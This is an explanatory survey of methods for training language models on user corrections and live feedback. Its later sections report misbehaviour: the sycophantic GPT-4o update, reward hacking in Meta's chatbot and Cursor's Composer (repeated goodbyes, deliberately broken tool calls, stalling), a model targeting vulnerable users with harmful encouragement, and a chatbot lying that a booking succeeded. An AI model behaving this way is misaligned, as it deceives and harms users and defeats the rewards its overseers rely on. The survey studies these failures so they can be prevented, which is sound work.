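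For the emoji complaint, such a penalty would let the model change how it writes emails to the boss while keeping its birthday messages, recipes and code close to the reference model's. This works only if the developer can tell which prompts the complaint doesn't cover, which is easy for a message to the user's sister but harder for an email to the boss's assistant.

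## Teaching a written correction where it applies and where it does not

The complaint "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss" states where it applies, so a developer can tell that training on it shouldn't change how the model writes birthday messages. A preference pair lacks this information because it records only which answer the rater preferred. Even with a written complaint, a person or a model can drop the words "to my boss" when turning it into training examples.

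### Training on revised answers

The simplest approach is to have a model revise its answer using a comment, then train it to write the revised answer directly. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022) tried this in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, with 100 comments they wrote on summaries of Reddit posts. InstructGPT produced 20 revisions of each summary, and another model picked the revision closest in meaning to the comment. They then fine-tuned GPT-3 to write the chosen revision from the post alone. Human judges preferred the fine-tuned model's summaries to those by Reddit users 51% of the time, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned on the unrevised summaries. The test used only 100 posts, so the difference could be due to chance.

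*Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023) was a larger study with a more modest result. Paid annotators commented on 5,000 summaries. With 100 of these comments, training on revisions did no better than training on the original summaries. With all 5,000, judges preferred the model's summaries to high-quality human ones 31% of the time, compared with 27% after training on the original summaries and 29% after training on the human ones. The 31% rose to 51% when a reward model trained on comparisons picked the best of 64 summaries, which suggests that a model learns partly different things from comments and comparisons.

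The revision step is the weak point. Only 57% of the chosen revisions fixed the most important fault mentioned in the comment, and 31% of revisions made without the comment fixed it too. To choose among five revisions, the researchers asked a language model which ones had incorporated the comment. Its choice beat a random revision 56% of the time, but picking the longest revision did so 65% of the time. Today's models follow comments much better than GPT-3 did, but a model that misunderstands a comment will still train on its own misunderstanding.

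Programming allows a better check because revised code can be tested. In *Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback* (2023), people commented on programs that had failed their tests, a model revised the programs, and only revisions that passed became training examples. An email to the boss has no such tests, although a simple program could confirm that the revised draft contains no emojis.

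For the emoji complaint, this approach would produce one training example, in which the user's request for an email about Friday is followed by an email without emojis. The complaint "Never use emojis" would produce the same example. The example doesn't train the model to keep using emojis in messages to the user's sister, so its effect on those messages depends on how much the model's gradients for the two kinds of message overlap.

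### Generating examples on both sides of the boundary

Stephan and colleagues' method, C3PO (Contextualized Critiques with Constrained Preference Optimization), builds training data that shows where a correction applies and where it doesn't. Starting from only the complaint, GPT-4 lists categories of prompts it could apply to, then writes two kinds of prompt for each category. *In-scope* prompts require the correction. *Near-scope* prompts resemble them in wording or subject but don't require it. *Out-of-scope* prompts, which are unrelated to the complaint, come from an existing dataset.

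One piece of feedback in the tests was to answer Python coding questions with code and no explanations. "Write a basic Queue class in Python" was in scope, and "What good C++ libraries are there for trees?" was near scope.

The model then answers every prompt normally. For in-scope prompts, it also revises its answer to follow the complaint, and the two answers form a preference pair in which the revised one is preferred. For all other prompts, the model's normal answer becomes the training target. The table uses invented prompts to show how this might work for the emoji complaint.

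| Kind of prompt | Example | Training |
|---|---|---|
| In scope | Email my boss to ask for Friday off | DPO, preferring the revised answer to the old one |
| Near scope | Email my sister about my boss's party | Imitation of the old answer |
| Out of scope | Explain how volcanoes form | Imitation of the old answer |

The loss adds the three parts together:

loss = DPO loss on in-scope pairs + λ₁ × imitation loss on out-of-scope answers + λ₂ × imitation loss on near-scope answers

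The numbers λ₁ and λ₂ set how strongly training protects the model's old behaviour.

In-scope pairs differ from ordinary preference pairs because both answers come from known distributions. The rejected answer comes from the model as it was, and the preferred one from the same model revising with the complaint in view. Stephan and colleagues prove that such pairs fit the Bradley-Terry formula, and that the best policy is

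new probability ∝ (probability when revising)^(1/β) × (old probability)^(1 − 1/β)

Suppose the model writes a plain email to the boss 20% of the time, and 90% of the time when it revises. The best policy then writes a plain email 90% of the time with β = 1 and 99.7% of the time with β = 0.5, so the correction has a finite target in theory. In practice each prompt has only one pair, so the DPO loss keeps falling as the margin between the two responses widens, and the researchers trained for a single epoch.

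The experiment covered 100 complaints, half written by the researchers and half by GPT-4, and used a Mistral model with 7 billion weights. For each complaint, the researchers used 960 near-scope and 960 out-of-scope prompts, and kept a fifth of the prompts in each of 32 categories for testing. GPT-4 compared each new answer with the old one and scored the change from −1 to 1, where 1 meant that the new answer followed the complaint much better. For 14 of the complaints, a simple rule did this instead of GPT-4.

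In-scope adherence is the average score on in-scope prompts and should be high. Out-of-scope change is the average absolute score on the other prompts and should be close to 0. The overall score is the average of in-scope adherence and 1 minus out-of-scope change.

| Method | In-scope adherence | Out-of-scope change | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint in the prompt | 0.677 | 0.503 | 0.59 |
| Complaint in the prompt, with reasoning about whether it applies | 0.402 | 0.246 | 0.58 |
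| Imitation of revised answers | 0.470 | 0.269 | 0.60 |
| Imitation of revised answers, and of old answers elsewhere | 0.367 | 0.133 | 0.62 |
| DPO on in-scope pairs only | 0.326 | 0.517 | 0.40 |
| C3PO | 0.563 | 0.150 | 0.71 |

A model that ignored every complaint would score 0 on both measures and 0.5 overall. Plain DPO scored worse overall than no training because it changed answers outside the scope more than answers inside it. Adding the imitation losses protected other prompts and raised in-scope adherence from 0.326 to 0.563. DPO alone may have damaged the model's answers in general, and training on sensible old answers may have prevented this.

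Protecting the model's old behaviour too strictly can also make it worse at following the correction where it applies. The imitation loss trains the model on one sampled answer to each prompt, which leaves it some freedom to change how likely other wordings are. When the researchers instead penalised any difference from the old model's full distribution at every token, in-scope adherence fell substantially, even though they applied the penalty only to out-of-scope prompts. The weights that produce plain emails to the boss also help produce other text, so preventing any change elsewhere leaves the model little room to learn the correction.

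Users usually want more than one correction. Stephan and colleagues trained separate adapters for 20 corrections, grouped them into 10 pairs and added the weights of the two adapters in each pair. The combined models followed both corrections almost as well as the separate models had followed one, and their behavior changed no more than the separate models' had where the corrections did not apply. The researchers never combined more than two adapters, but if the method also works for larger numbers, a developer could add a user's new correction without retraining on the old ones.

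The main limitation is that GPT-4 determines where the correction applies. The test prompts came from the same GPT-4 categories as the training prompts, so the results measure how well the model learned the scope GPT-4 set, which may not match the user's. For example, GPT-4 might classify an email to the boss's assistant as near scope when the user would want no emojis in it. GPT-4 also has no information that "Dana" is the boss, so the fine-tuned model could still use emojis when asked to "Email Dana about Friday."

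### Learning from the user's next message

C3PO needs a complaint in the form of a rule, and most users don't write rules. They write "too long" or "that's not what I asked". Kleine Buening and colleagues can train on such messages directly, by comparing the model's token probabilities with and without the message in the prompt. They call the probabilities with the message the *hindsight distribution*, because they reflect what the model would have written had it known the user's reaction. Each token in the original answer gets the score

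log(probability with the user's message / probability without it)

Training raises the probability of tokens with positive scores and lowers the probability of tokens with negative scores. On average, this has the same effect as reducing the KL divergence between the policy and the hindsight distribution. This is called *self-distillation* because the model acts as its own teacher.

Suppose an email to the boss contains a party emoji, and the model's probability for that emoji drops from 0.30 to 0.01 when the complaint is added to its context. The emoji's score is −3.4. If the probability of the word "Friday" rises from 0.60 to 0.62, its score is +0.03. A thumbs down would have penalized both tokens equally, but this update applies almost entirely to the emoji.

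Irrelevant messages have little effect. In one example, a user asked for an email to a colleague about a project and then asked "What is 27*4?" The second question was unrelated to the email, so all the scores were close to zero. Across about a dozen such examples, the scores were small or slightly positive.

The researchers trained several models on 14,000 conversations between real users and older OpenAI models, with about 50,000 user replies in total. The conversations came from a subset, about 3% of a larger collection, chosen because the users had expressed dissatisfaction or asked for corrections. For comparison, they also trained on 14,000 random conversations from the full collection. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B on tests of answer quality (AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, in which another model judges the answers), instruction following (IFEval) and knowledge (MMLU-Pro).

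| Training data | AlpacaEval 2.0 | IFEval | Arena-Hard, mathematics and code | Arena-Hard, creative writing | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.3% | 83.9% | 14.0% | 13.7% | 62.5% |
| Curated conversations | 51.9% | 85.0% | 15.5% | 16.2% | 63.3% |
| Random conversations | 50.7% | 84.5% | 13.4% | 14.0% | 62.4% |

The gains are small but consistent when the data is curated, and mostly disappear when it is random. They don't come from copying the answers in the conversations. Training the smaller Qwen3-4B to imitate those answers lowered its AlpacaEval score from 37.9% to 18.9%, while self-distillation raised it to 46.1%.

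The method can also adapt a model to one person. Another language model played a user who wanted short, casual summaries suitable for beginners. After 50 replies from this user, the trained model's summaries beat the original model's more than 85% of the time, and after 200 replies more than 95% of the time. This was as good as or better than telling the model what the user wanted. When the user switched to the opposite preferences after 250 replies, the model adapted to the new preferences. In a separate experiment, a model learned three compatible preferences one after another without losing the earlier ones.

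However, these simulated preferences applied to every answer. One simulated user, for example, disliked emojis everywhere, not only in emails to a boss. The experiments therefore couldn't detect overgeneralisation, and there is good reason to expect it. The model rereads the complaint alongside an email to the boss, where following "no emojis" or "no emojis with my boss" would mean making the same changes. The tokens would get nearly the same scores under either complaint, so the restriction would have almost no effect on the update. The model would learn to keep emojis in birthday messages only if the user also reacted to a birthday message.

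Kleine Buening and colleagues also warn that the method cannot distinguish benign signals from adversarial ones. If a user presses the model to mislead or break its safety rules, the hindsight distribution may shift in that direction, and training then makes the shift permanent. They suggest adding principles to the hindsight prompt to guide how the model interprets the user's message.

### Feedback that leaves the good parts alone

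The feedback a model reads before it reconsiders its answer makes a large difference to the update. *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* (Kara and Ersoy, 2026) compared two kinds of feedback while training Qwen3-1.7B on 282 mathematics problems. In one condition, the model reread its attempt alongside a correct solution. In the other, it read a larger model's critique, which copied the correct steps word for word and rewrote the first wrong step. A third condition used GRPO, with a reward only for the right final answer.

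| Training | Average accuracy | Accuracy of the most common of 12 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for the right answer | 19.7% | 26.7% |
| Correct solution as feedback | 30.6% | 43.3% |
| Step-by-step critique as feedback | 35.8% | 56.7% |

The token scores explain the difference. A correct solution usually differs from the model's attempt in wording and notation, so after reading one, the model gave lower probabilities to nearly every token of its attempt, even when the attempt was right. When the model read the critique instead, the scores were positive on correct steps and sharply negative around the error.

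The critique had to repeat the correct steps and avoid quoting the wrong ones. If it confirmed that a step was correct without repeating it, the scores on that step drifted below zero. If it quoted a wrong step before correcting it, the scores were mostly positive, even on the error. Kara and Ersoy suggest that the model tends to repeat any text it has just seen in the prompt.

The test had only 30 problems, and the researchers reported each method's best result across all saved versions of the model, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. For the emoji complaint, the result suggests that a user's edit is better feedback if it deletes the emojis and leaves the rest of the email unchanged. If the user rewrites the whole email, training may also discourage greetings and phrases the user didn't object to.

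### Separating requirements from optional changes

A single message can call for several changes with different scopes. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presents SLIFT (Self-Learning from Interaction Feedback via Task-Relative Specialization), a method that splits each message into parts and treats them differently. The model being trained splits the message, then labels each part according to whether an answer to the original request could leave that part out and still be fully valid.

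A part of a written correction is a *Fix* if every fully valid answer to the request satisfies it, and a *Spec* if only some of them do. It is *Null* if it gives no reliable guidance for answering the request, for instance because it is ambiguous, contradicts the request or asks for something else.

Suppose the user asked for an email to their boss requesting Friday off, then replied, "I said Friday, not Thursday. Don't use emojis with my boss. And write a birthday message for my sister."

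| Part of the message | Could a valid answer leave it out? | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The day is Friday | No, the request named the day | Fix |
| No emojis with the boss | Yes, the request didn't mention emojis | Spec |
| Write a birthday message | It is a separate request | Null |

Qwen3-8B labelled 19% of the points that users raised in real conversations as Fix, 43% as Spec and 38% as Null. If these labels are roughly right, fewer than a fifth of those points should change the model's default behaviour.

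SLIFT trains two LoRA adapters on the same frozen model. The first, which the researchers call the Generalist, learns only from Fix parts, through a form of self-distillation. At each token of the logged answer, its loss is

KL(Generalist ‖ original model with the Fix parts in its prompt) + 0.5 × KL(Generalist ‖ original model without them)

The first term pulls the Generalist towards the corrected behaviour, and the second, a *behavioural anchor*, pulls it back towards the old one. The distribution that best balances the two is proportional to the corrected probability to the power 2/3 times the old probability to the power 1/3. If the original model gets a detail right 20% of the time, and 90% of the time after reading the correction, the Generalist should get it right about 73% of the time.

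Unlike C3PO's anchor, this one applies to the logged answers that the correction is supposed to change, so it weakens the correction as well as its side effects. No term in the loss directly protects birthday messages or other prompts. The experiments also included no run without the anchor to measure its contribution.

The second adapter, the Specialist, handles Spec parts. It reads a request and the Generalist's answer, and outputs either KEEP, or APPLY with a short instruction. If it outputs APPLY, the Generalist revises the answer once; otherwise the user gets the answer unchanged. In one logged case, the request was for an email asking a manager for feedback on a dashboard. The Generalist's draft covered everything, and the Specialist's instruction was to shorten the opening and put two questions in bullet points for a busy reader.

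The original model creates the Specialist's training examples by comparing the Spec parts of a user's message with the Generalist's answer and deciding what is still missing. Its instructions allow a change only if something in the request or the answer shows that the change is appropriate; the user's asking for it is not enough. The word "boss" in a request plausibly signals that emojis are out of place, so the Specialist could still learn to remove them. But if a user dislikes emojis in recipes, nothing in a recipe request shows this, and the Specialist would learn to output KEEP. SLIFT therefore doesn't apply one user's unusual taste to everyone else, but it also can't learn that taste for the user who has it.

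Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Ministral3-14B on simulated feedback from MemoryBench, a benchmark that tests whether models improve on new tasks after feedback on earlier ones. SLIFT raised Qwen's average score from 49.2 to 55.9 and Ministral's from 49.8 to 53.2. They also trained both models on 15,000 examples of feedback from real users. Qwen's IFEval score rose from 82.6% to 86.4% and its AlpacaEval score from 44.5% to 47.7%, while its MMLU-Pro score hardly changed.

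Self-distillation on users' whole messages did worse in Li and colleagues' tests than in Kleine Buening and colleagues' own. Training this way on real feedback lowered Qwen's IFEval score to 79.8% and its AlpacaEval score to 41.8%. Li and colleagues used different conversations and trained an adapter, and either could explain the different results. Until someone resolves the disagreement, the gains from raw user messages look unreliable.

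The researchers also removed parts of SLIFT one at a time. The table shows the results for Ministral3-14B.

| Version | MemoryBench average | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 49.8 | 65.9% | 63.8% |
| Full SLIFT | 53.2 | 69.7% | 66.4% |
| One label for each whole message | 51.3 | 67.9% | 65.2% |
| Labels assigned without seeing the request | 50.7 | 67.3% | 64.0% |
| Fix and Spec parts both train the Generalist | 51.1 | 67.6% | 64.6% |
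| Spec parts discarded | 51.4 | 67.3% | 64.3% |
| Specialist never trained to output KEEP | 50.9 | 57.6% | 64.1% |

Removing the KEEP examples, which teach the Specialist when to leave an answer alone, caused the largest drop. The IFEval score fell 12 points, to well below the original model's, because a Specialist that always changes something can break instructions that the answer already followed.

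The evidence for separate adapters is weaker. Letting Spec parts change the default behaviour gave nearly the same scores as discarding them, so overgeneralisation did little measurable harm on these tests. The full version beat both, but it also gets a second attempt at some answers. In Scheurer and colleagues' 2023 experiments, judges preferred a model's revised summaries to its originals 59% of the time even when the model revised them without feedback. Some of the Specialist's benefit may also come from the second attempt, although the Specialist edited only about 12% of AlpacaEval answers.

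Simulated feedback also makes the task easier. A judge model rated 97% of the simulated first replies in the MemoryBench data as relevant, specific and usable for improving the answer, compared with 50% of first replies from real users.

### Who decides the scope

Each method leaves the scope of a correction to a different process, which leads to different mistakes.

| Method | What sets the scope | How the emoji correction can fail |
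|---|---|---|
| C3PO | GPT-4's choice of prompts | Emails to the boss's assistant end up on the wrong side |
| Self-distillation | How closely other prompts resemble the email inside the model | Birthday messages lose their emojis |
| SLIFT | The model's labels, then the Specialist's choice for each answer | Every user's emails lose their emojis, or the boss still gets them |

Mistakes in C3PO's scope are the easiest to find, because the scope is a list of prompts that a person can read before training. If an email to the assistant is in the wrong group, the developer can move it. Self-distillation produces no such list, so a developer discovers its scope only by testing the trained model.

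People can also read and correct SLIFT's labels, and Li and colleagues had another language model check samples of them. That model classified 44 of 500 parts of real users' messages labelled Fix as optional. These errors matter most, because the Generalist learns one person's taste as a requirement for everybody. Of 500 parts labelled Spec, 45 appeared to be requirements, which SLIFT would apply less reliably than it should. Agreement was higher on simulated feedback, at about 92% for both labels.

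None of the three methods involves asking the user, who knows where the correction should apply. After the emoji complaint, an assistant could ask whether the rule also covers emails to colleagues. C3PO's near-scope prompts would suit such questions, because they are the cases where a reasonable reader might misjudge whether the complaint applies. Two or three answers could clarify its scope more than another thousand generated examples.

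A test of the correction should report results separately for in-scope, near-scope and out-of-scope prompts, however the scope is set. For this complaint, the in-scope prompts would be emails to the boss on subjects absent from training. The near-scope prompts would include emails to colleagues, chat messages to the boss and a letter to the sister that mentions the boss. Recipes and code would be out of scope. Averaging the near-scope and out-of-scope results can hide a serious fault, because a model can leave every recipe unchanged and still strip the emojis from all the user's personal emails. General benchmarks such as AlpacaEval are even less suitable, because they contain few prompts near the boundary of any particular complaint. C3PO's results are therefore better evidence about scope than the other two methods' higher benchmark scores.

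The phrase "my boss" refers to a different person for each user, and some of those bosses like emojis. No set of prompts can remove this difficulty. If a developer trains the correction into weights that all users share, it will apply to every user's boss. Limiting the correction to one user requires either training a separate adapter for that user or storing the correction outside the weights.

### Keeping the correction out of the weights

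An assistant can store the user's correction and add it to the prompt of every later conversation with that user. The note keeps the user's own wording, including the condition that it applies only to the boss. It can't affect other users, and the user can read, change or delete it. Undoing a trained correction means removing an adapter or training the model again.

Storing the correction as text doesn't guarantee that the model will apply it only where it is relevant. In Stephan and colleagues' tests, putting the correction in the prompt gave the highest in-scope adherence of any method, 0.677. But it also changed other answers by 0.503, more than three times as much as C3PO, even though the prompt included an instruction to apply the correction only where it was relevant. Asking the model to first reason about relevance halved the unwanted change but reduced adherence by about 40%. These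 figures come from a 7-billion-parameter model released in 2023. Current models should be considerably better at judging when a correction applies, so the gap is probably smaller now.

Notes also accumulate. Two hundred 15-token corrections would add 3,000 tokens to every request, and some would contradict each other. Memory systems deal with this by storing past exchanges and retrieving only those that seem relevant. Li and colleagues tested four such systems on MemoryBench, along with two simpler search methods that added the five most similar past exchanges to the prompt. Qwen3-8B averaged 49.2 on its own, about 48.9 with the search methods, and between 43.0 and 47.5 with the memory systems. Ministral3-14B showed the same pattern.

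This result is evidence against using memory to make a model better at new tasks, which is what the benchmark measures. It is much weaker evidence about whether an assistant can remember that a particular user wants plain emails to their boss. To do that, the assistant has to retrieve one short sentence whenever the user writes to the boss, rather than find general lessons in hundreds of old exchanges.

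A third approach leaves the weights unchanged and adjusts the model's internal activations as it writes. *UPSHIFT* (Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues, 2026) compares the activations for the model's first answer in a conversation with those for its answer after the user's feedback. The average difference over a user's past conversations gives a *steering vector*, a list of numbers that the method adds to the model's activations whenever that user asks something new. The vector takes up no space in the prompt and needs no training.

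The researchers tested this with 40 simulated users, each of whom had 60 conversations with the model. On new topics, a judge model that knew each user's profile compared answers with and without steering. The best version scored 1,605 on an Elo scale, compared with 1,364 for the unsteered Qwen3-8B, a gap that corresponds to winning about 80% of direct comparisons. But for a sample of five users, steering with a user's own vector scored only 32 to 72 points higher than steering with other users' vectors. Much of the gain may therefore have come from changes that most of the simulated users wanted.

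A steering vector also adds the same numbers whether the model is writing an email to the boss or a birthday message. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a single vector can't choose between conflicting preferences according to the task. If a user asks for fewer emojis in work emails and more in party invitations, the two requests will partly cancel out when averaged.

A stored sentence is the better starting point for one person's rule about one boss. It states the rule's scope in words, and mistakes affect only the person who can correct them. Training makes more sense for corrections that hold for everyone, such as getting the requested day right, and for rules that many users have independently asked for. It may also help when a user's notes have grown too long for the prompt, though a C3PO adapter for that user would need nearly 2,000 out-of-scope prompts per correction just to teach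 the model where the correction does not apply.

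## Training on feedback from live users

Users of a popular product constantly react to its answers, and the company can learn from these reactions which corrections many users want. The reactions cost nothing to collect and come from the people the product is meant to serve, whereas hired raters follow the company's instructions. But in April 2025, an update trained partly on such reactions made ChatGPT so flattering that OpenAI began withdrawing the update four days after the release started.

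### Turning reactions into rewards

Users rarely compare two answers to the same prompt; they react to a single answer, if they react at all. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained on the heart emoji that people can attach to an answer from its Meta AI chatbot. Only about 0.1% of answers received a heart. The researchers assembled a million conversations, 10% of them with hearts, and trained a reward model with 8 billion weights to predict whether an answer would get one. If p is the predicted probability, the loss is −log p for an answer with a heart and −log(1 − p) for an answer without one.

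Without pairs, it is harder to tell whether a heart reflects the answer or the topic. To measure the loss in accuracy, the researchers took a public set of comparisons, kept one answer at random from each pair and labelled it good or bad. A reward model trained on these single answers was only 3% less accurate at ranking answers than one trained on the full pairs. However, the labels came from raters who had seen both answers, so we can learn little from the test about the other ways users differ from raters.

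The code editor Cursor has a more direct signal. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit, and the programmer either accepts the suggestion or carries on typing. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If users would accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it earns on average

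0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Cursor's model maximizes its reward by showing only suggestions with more than a 25% chance of acceptance. The method needs on-policy data, and Cursor takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next training step. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. These figures imply only about 1% more accepted suggestions (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so nearly all the benefit came from leaving out suggestions that users would have rejected.

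### How users differ from paid raters

A paid rater judges every answer in a batch, but users choose which answers to react to, so silence is ambiguous. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) gives the example of a user who is satisfied with an answer but doesn't copy it. Some answers also attract more reactions than others, which can distort the totals. Suppose 1,000 people ask for an email to their boss and get one with emojis. If 200 of them love the emojis and 10% of those give a thumbs up, while the other 800 mildly dislike the emojis and 1% of those give a thumbs down, there will be 20 thumbs up and 8 thumbs down. The recorded feedback is 71% positive, although 80% of users would have preferred a plain email.

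Reactions can also depend on the point in the conversation. In Han and colleagues' data, people often used a heart to end a conversation warmly. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports the same habit with thumbs-up reactions to Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Users also tended to react positively to the final answer but not to the clarifying questions before it, so a reward model trained on their reactions favoured long answers over questions. The balance of positive and negative reactions varied between activities such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a reward model could predict reactions from the activity without assessing the answer.

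A deployed model also influences its own future training data. If it uses many emojis, the next version will train on logged conversations that contain many emojis. Nie and colleagues tested one part of this loop by removing all emojis from the text that their reward model scored. The reward model could no longer favour emojis, but the average emoji count still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of reinforcement learning. They attribute the rise to the policy imitating earlier messages in the conversation, and now clean up the training prompts as well.

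### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI started releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that this behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

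OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that the update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

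An added reward can do this without changing the original reward. Suppose a frank answer scores 1 point higher than a flattering answer on the original reward, but 2 points lower on a reward learned from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If the added reward has weight w, the frank answer's total lead is 1 − 2w. The table shows the result if the reference model writes both answers equally often and β = 0.5.

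| Weight on the thumbs reward | Frank answer's lead | Share of flattering answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 12% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 31% |
| 0.6 | −0.2 | 60% |

These numbers are invented. OpenAI's accounts don't give the real weights or separate the effect of the thumbs reward from the effects of the other changes, and OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment.

The update had generally done well in offline evaluations, which score a model's answers to prepared prompts. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small group of users and comparing their reactions and behaviour with those of other users. The group with the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not explicitly report sycophancy, and none of the tests required for release measured it. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions than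 to the testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI promised to let behavioural problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests, give hands-on testing more weight, let volunteers try some updates before release and announce even subtle changes. In its first account, it promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily when using feedback. OpenAI did not commit in either account to stop using thumbs ratings as a reward.

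### Why more users would not have helped

The GPT-4o failure was overoptimisation of a short-term signal that many users shared. Memorising one person's odd preference is a different problem, which matters less as more people give feedback. If each rating contains an independent error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the error in an average of n ratings has a standard deviation of 10/√n, which is 1 point for 100 ratings and 0.01 points for a million. But if people rate flattery 3 points too high on average, the average of a million ratings is still about 3 points too high.

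People seem to share this bias. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a conflict from their own lives with a model. Participants rated sycophantic answers higher in quality, trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again.

A shared bias also explains how the update could pass its A/B test. The test users probably enjoyed the same flattery as the users whose ratings had trained the model. For the same reason, holding out some users, as Verhoeven and colleagues did, would not have exposed the problem. OpenAI needed to measure something other than immediate approval.

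### Side effects in other products

To measure the effect of giving a user signal more weight, Han and colleagues trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. All three used the same weights for helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3) but different weights for predicted hearts. They then tested each version on at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate | Helpfulness score | Safety violations | Answers containing "bye" |
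|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

Hearts are so rare that a 28% increase means only about 28 more per 100,000 answers. The 9.7% increase is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 19%.

The models became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart. The model trained with the most weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to users who hadn't finished. This is *reward hacking*, in which a model raises its reward without doing the job better.

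Before this training, the reward model had seemed very reliable. Its average scores for ten earlier versions of the chatbot had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in how often users gave hearts in A/B tests, but those versions hadn't trained directly on hearts. The reward model correctly predicted that hearts would increase with this training, but hearts became a less reliable sign of a good answer.

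Nie and colleagues had a similar failure with the twelfth of their 15 models. In the A/B test, active users' engagement with the characters fell by 2.9%, and emoji use had also risen sharply. A reward model trained on conversations with the public scored the new model's answers above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, but one trained on conversations with Meta's own testers and contractors did so only 43.7% of the time. This gap is the same warning sign that Bai and colleagues looked for by training reward models on separate halves of their data.

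*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes two reward hacks that arose when Cursor trained Composer, a model that edits code and runs commands, on users' responses. At first, the training process discarded any example in which Composer called a tool incorrectly, so Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail to avoid a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. Composer later learned to put off risky edits by asking questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that Composer was making fewer edits and changed the reward.

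Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks work less well on real users, who are trying to get something done and so will, in effect, report each trick as a bug. This argument is convincing for visible failures, such as code that doesn't work, but much less so for flattery, because the flattered users may be pleased with it.

### When a model treats some users differently

Even if most users give sensible feedback, a model can learn to exploit the few who don't. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about a harmful temptation, such as drug use. Most rewarded sound advice, but a small group rewarded encouragement to give in. Even when this group made up only 2% of users, the model learned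 to encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

The group's small size offers little protection. Suppose 2% of users give a thumbs up only to encouragement, and the rest only to sound advice. Giving everyone sound advice earns approval from 98% of users, and giving everyone encouragement earns it from 2%. A model that gives each group what it rewards earns approval from all users. This strategy earns the highest reward however small the group is, as long as the users' messages reveal who belongs to it.

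The model learned to target susceptible users even when the researchers' prompts no longer described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Paid raters are harder to target because the model usually has no information about who will judge its answer, so it can exploit only weaknesses common among raters.

All the users in these experiments were simulated, and the researchers acknowledge that some of the feedback was unrealistic. The results show that training can produce this behaviour, but not how often it happens in real products. In the attack that Hillel and colleagues studied, one user deliberately changed the model for everyone, whereas here the people harmed are the susceptible users, who do nothing malicious.

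### Weighting and filtering the signal

Giving the user signal less weight reduces its side effects. With a weight of 0.1, Han and colleagues saw no repeated goodbyes, although the share of answers containing "bye" still nearly tripled. They suggest, but didn't test, counting hearts only for answers that also score highly on helpfulness, so that a warm goodbye can't make up for an unhelpful answer.

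Nie and colleagues base their main reinforcement learning reward on trained annotators' comparisons, and decided against using user reactions as a direct reward. They use predictions of whether a user will give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation only to help rank candidate answers for supervised fine-tuning, which limits how hard the policy can optimise against the user signal. They also aim to keep a new model's win rate over the old one, as judged by the reward models, below 65% and ideally near 60%. The next three versions improved engagement again, but other things changed too, and the evidence for the 65% limit is mainly one failure.

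Some feedback is predictably wrong because users seldom reward a refusal, even when refusing is right. Han and colleagues tried to filter out such examples with a simple safety classifier, but this made little difference, so they relied on the separate safety reward. *WildReward* (2026) reports more success in training reward models on real conversations. Its method checks whether refusals were justified and looks for approval that users expressed only indirectly, and both steps improved the results.

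Filtering with another model can also change the form of the manipulation. Williams and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but not in a setting where users asked the chatbot to book a ticket and the booking tool failed. The chatbot learned to lie that the booking had succeeded when trained without the filter, and to talk users out of the trip when trained with it. Current models should make better filters than GPT-4o-mini, but subtle persuasion will still be harder to recognise than a lie.

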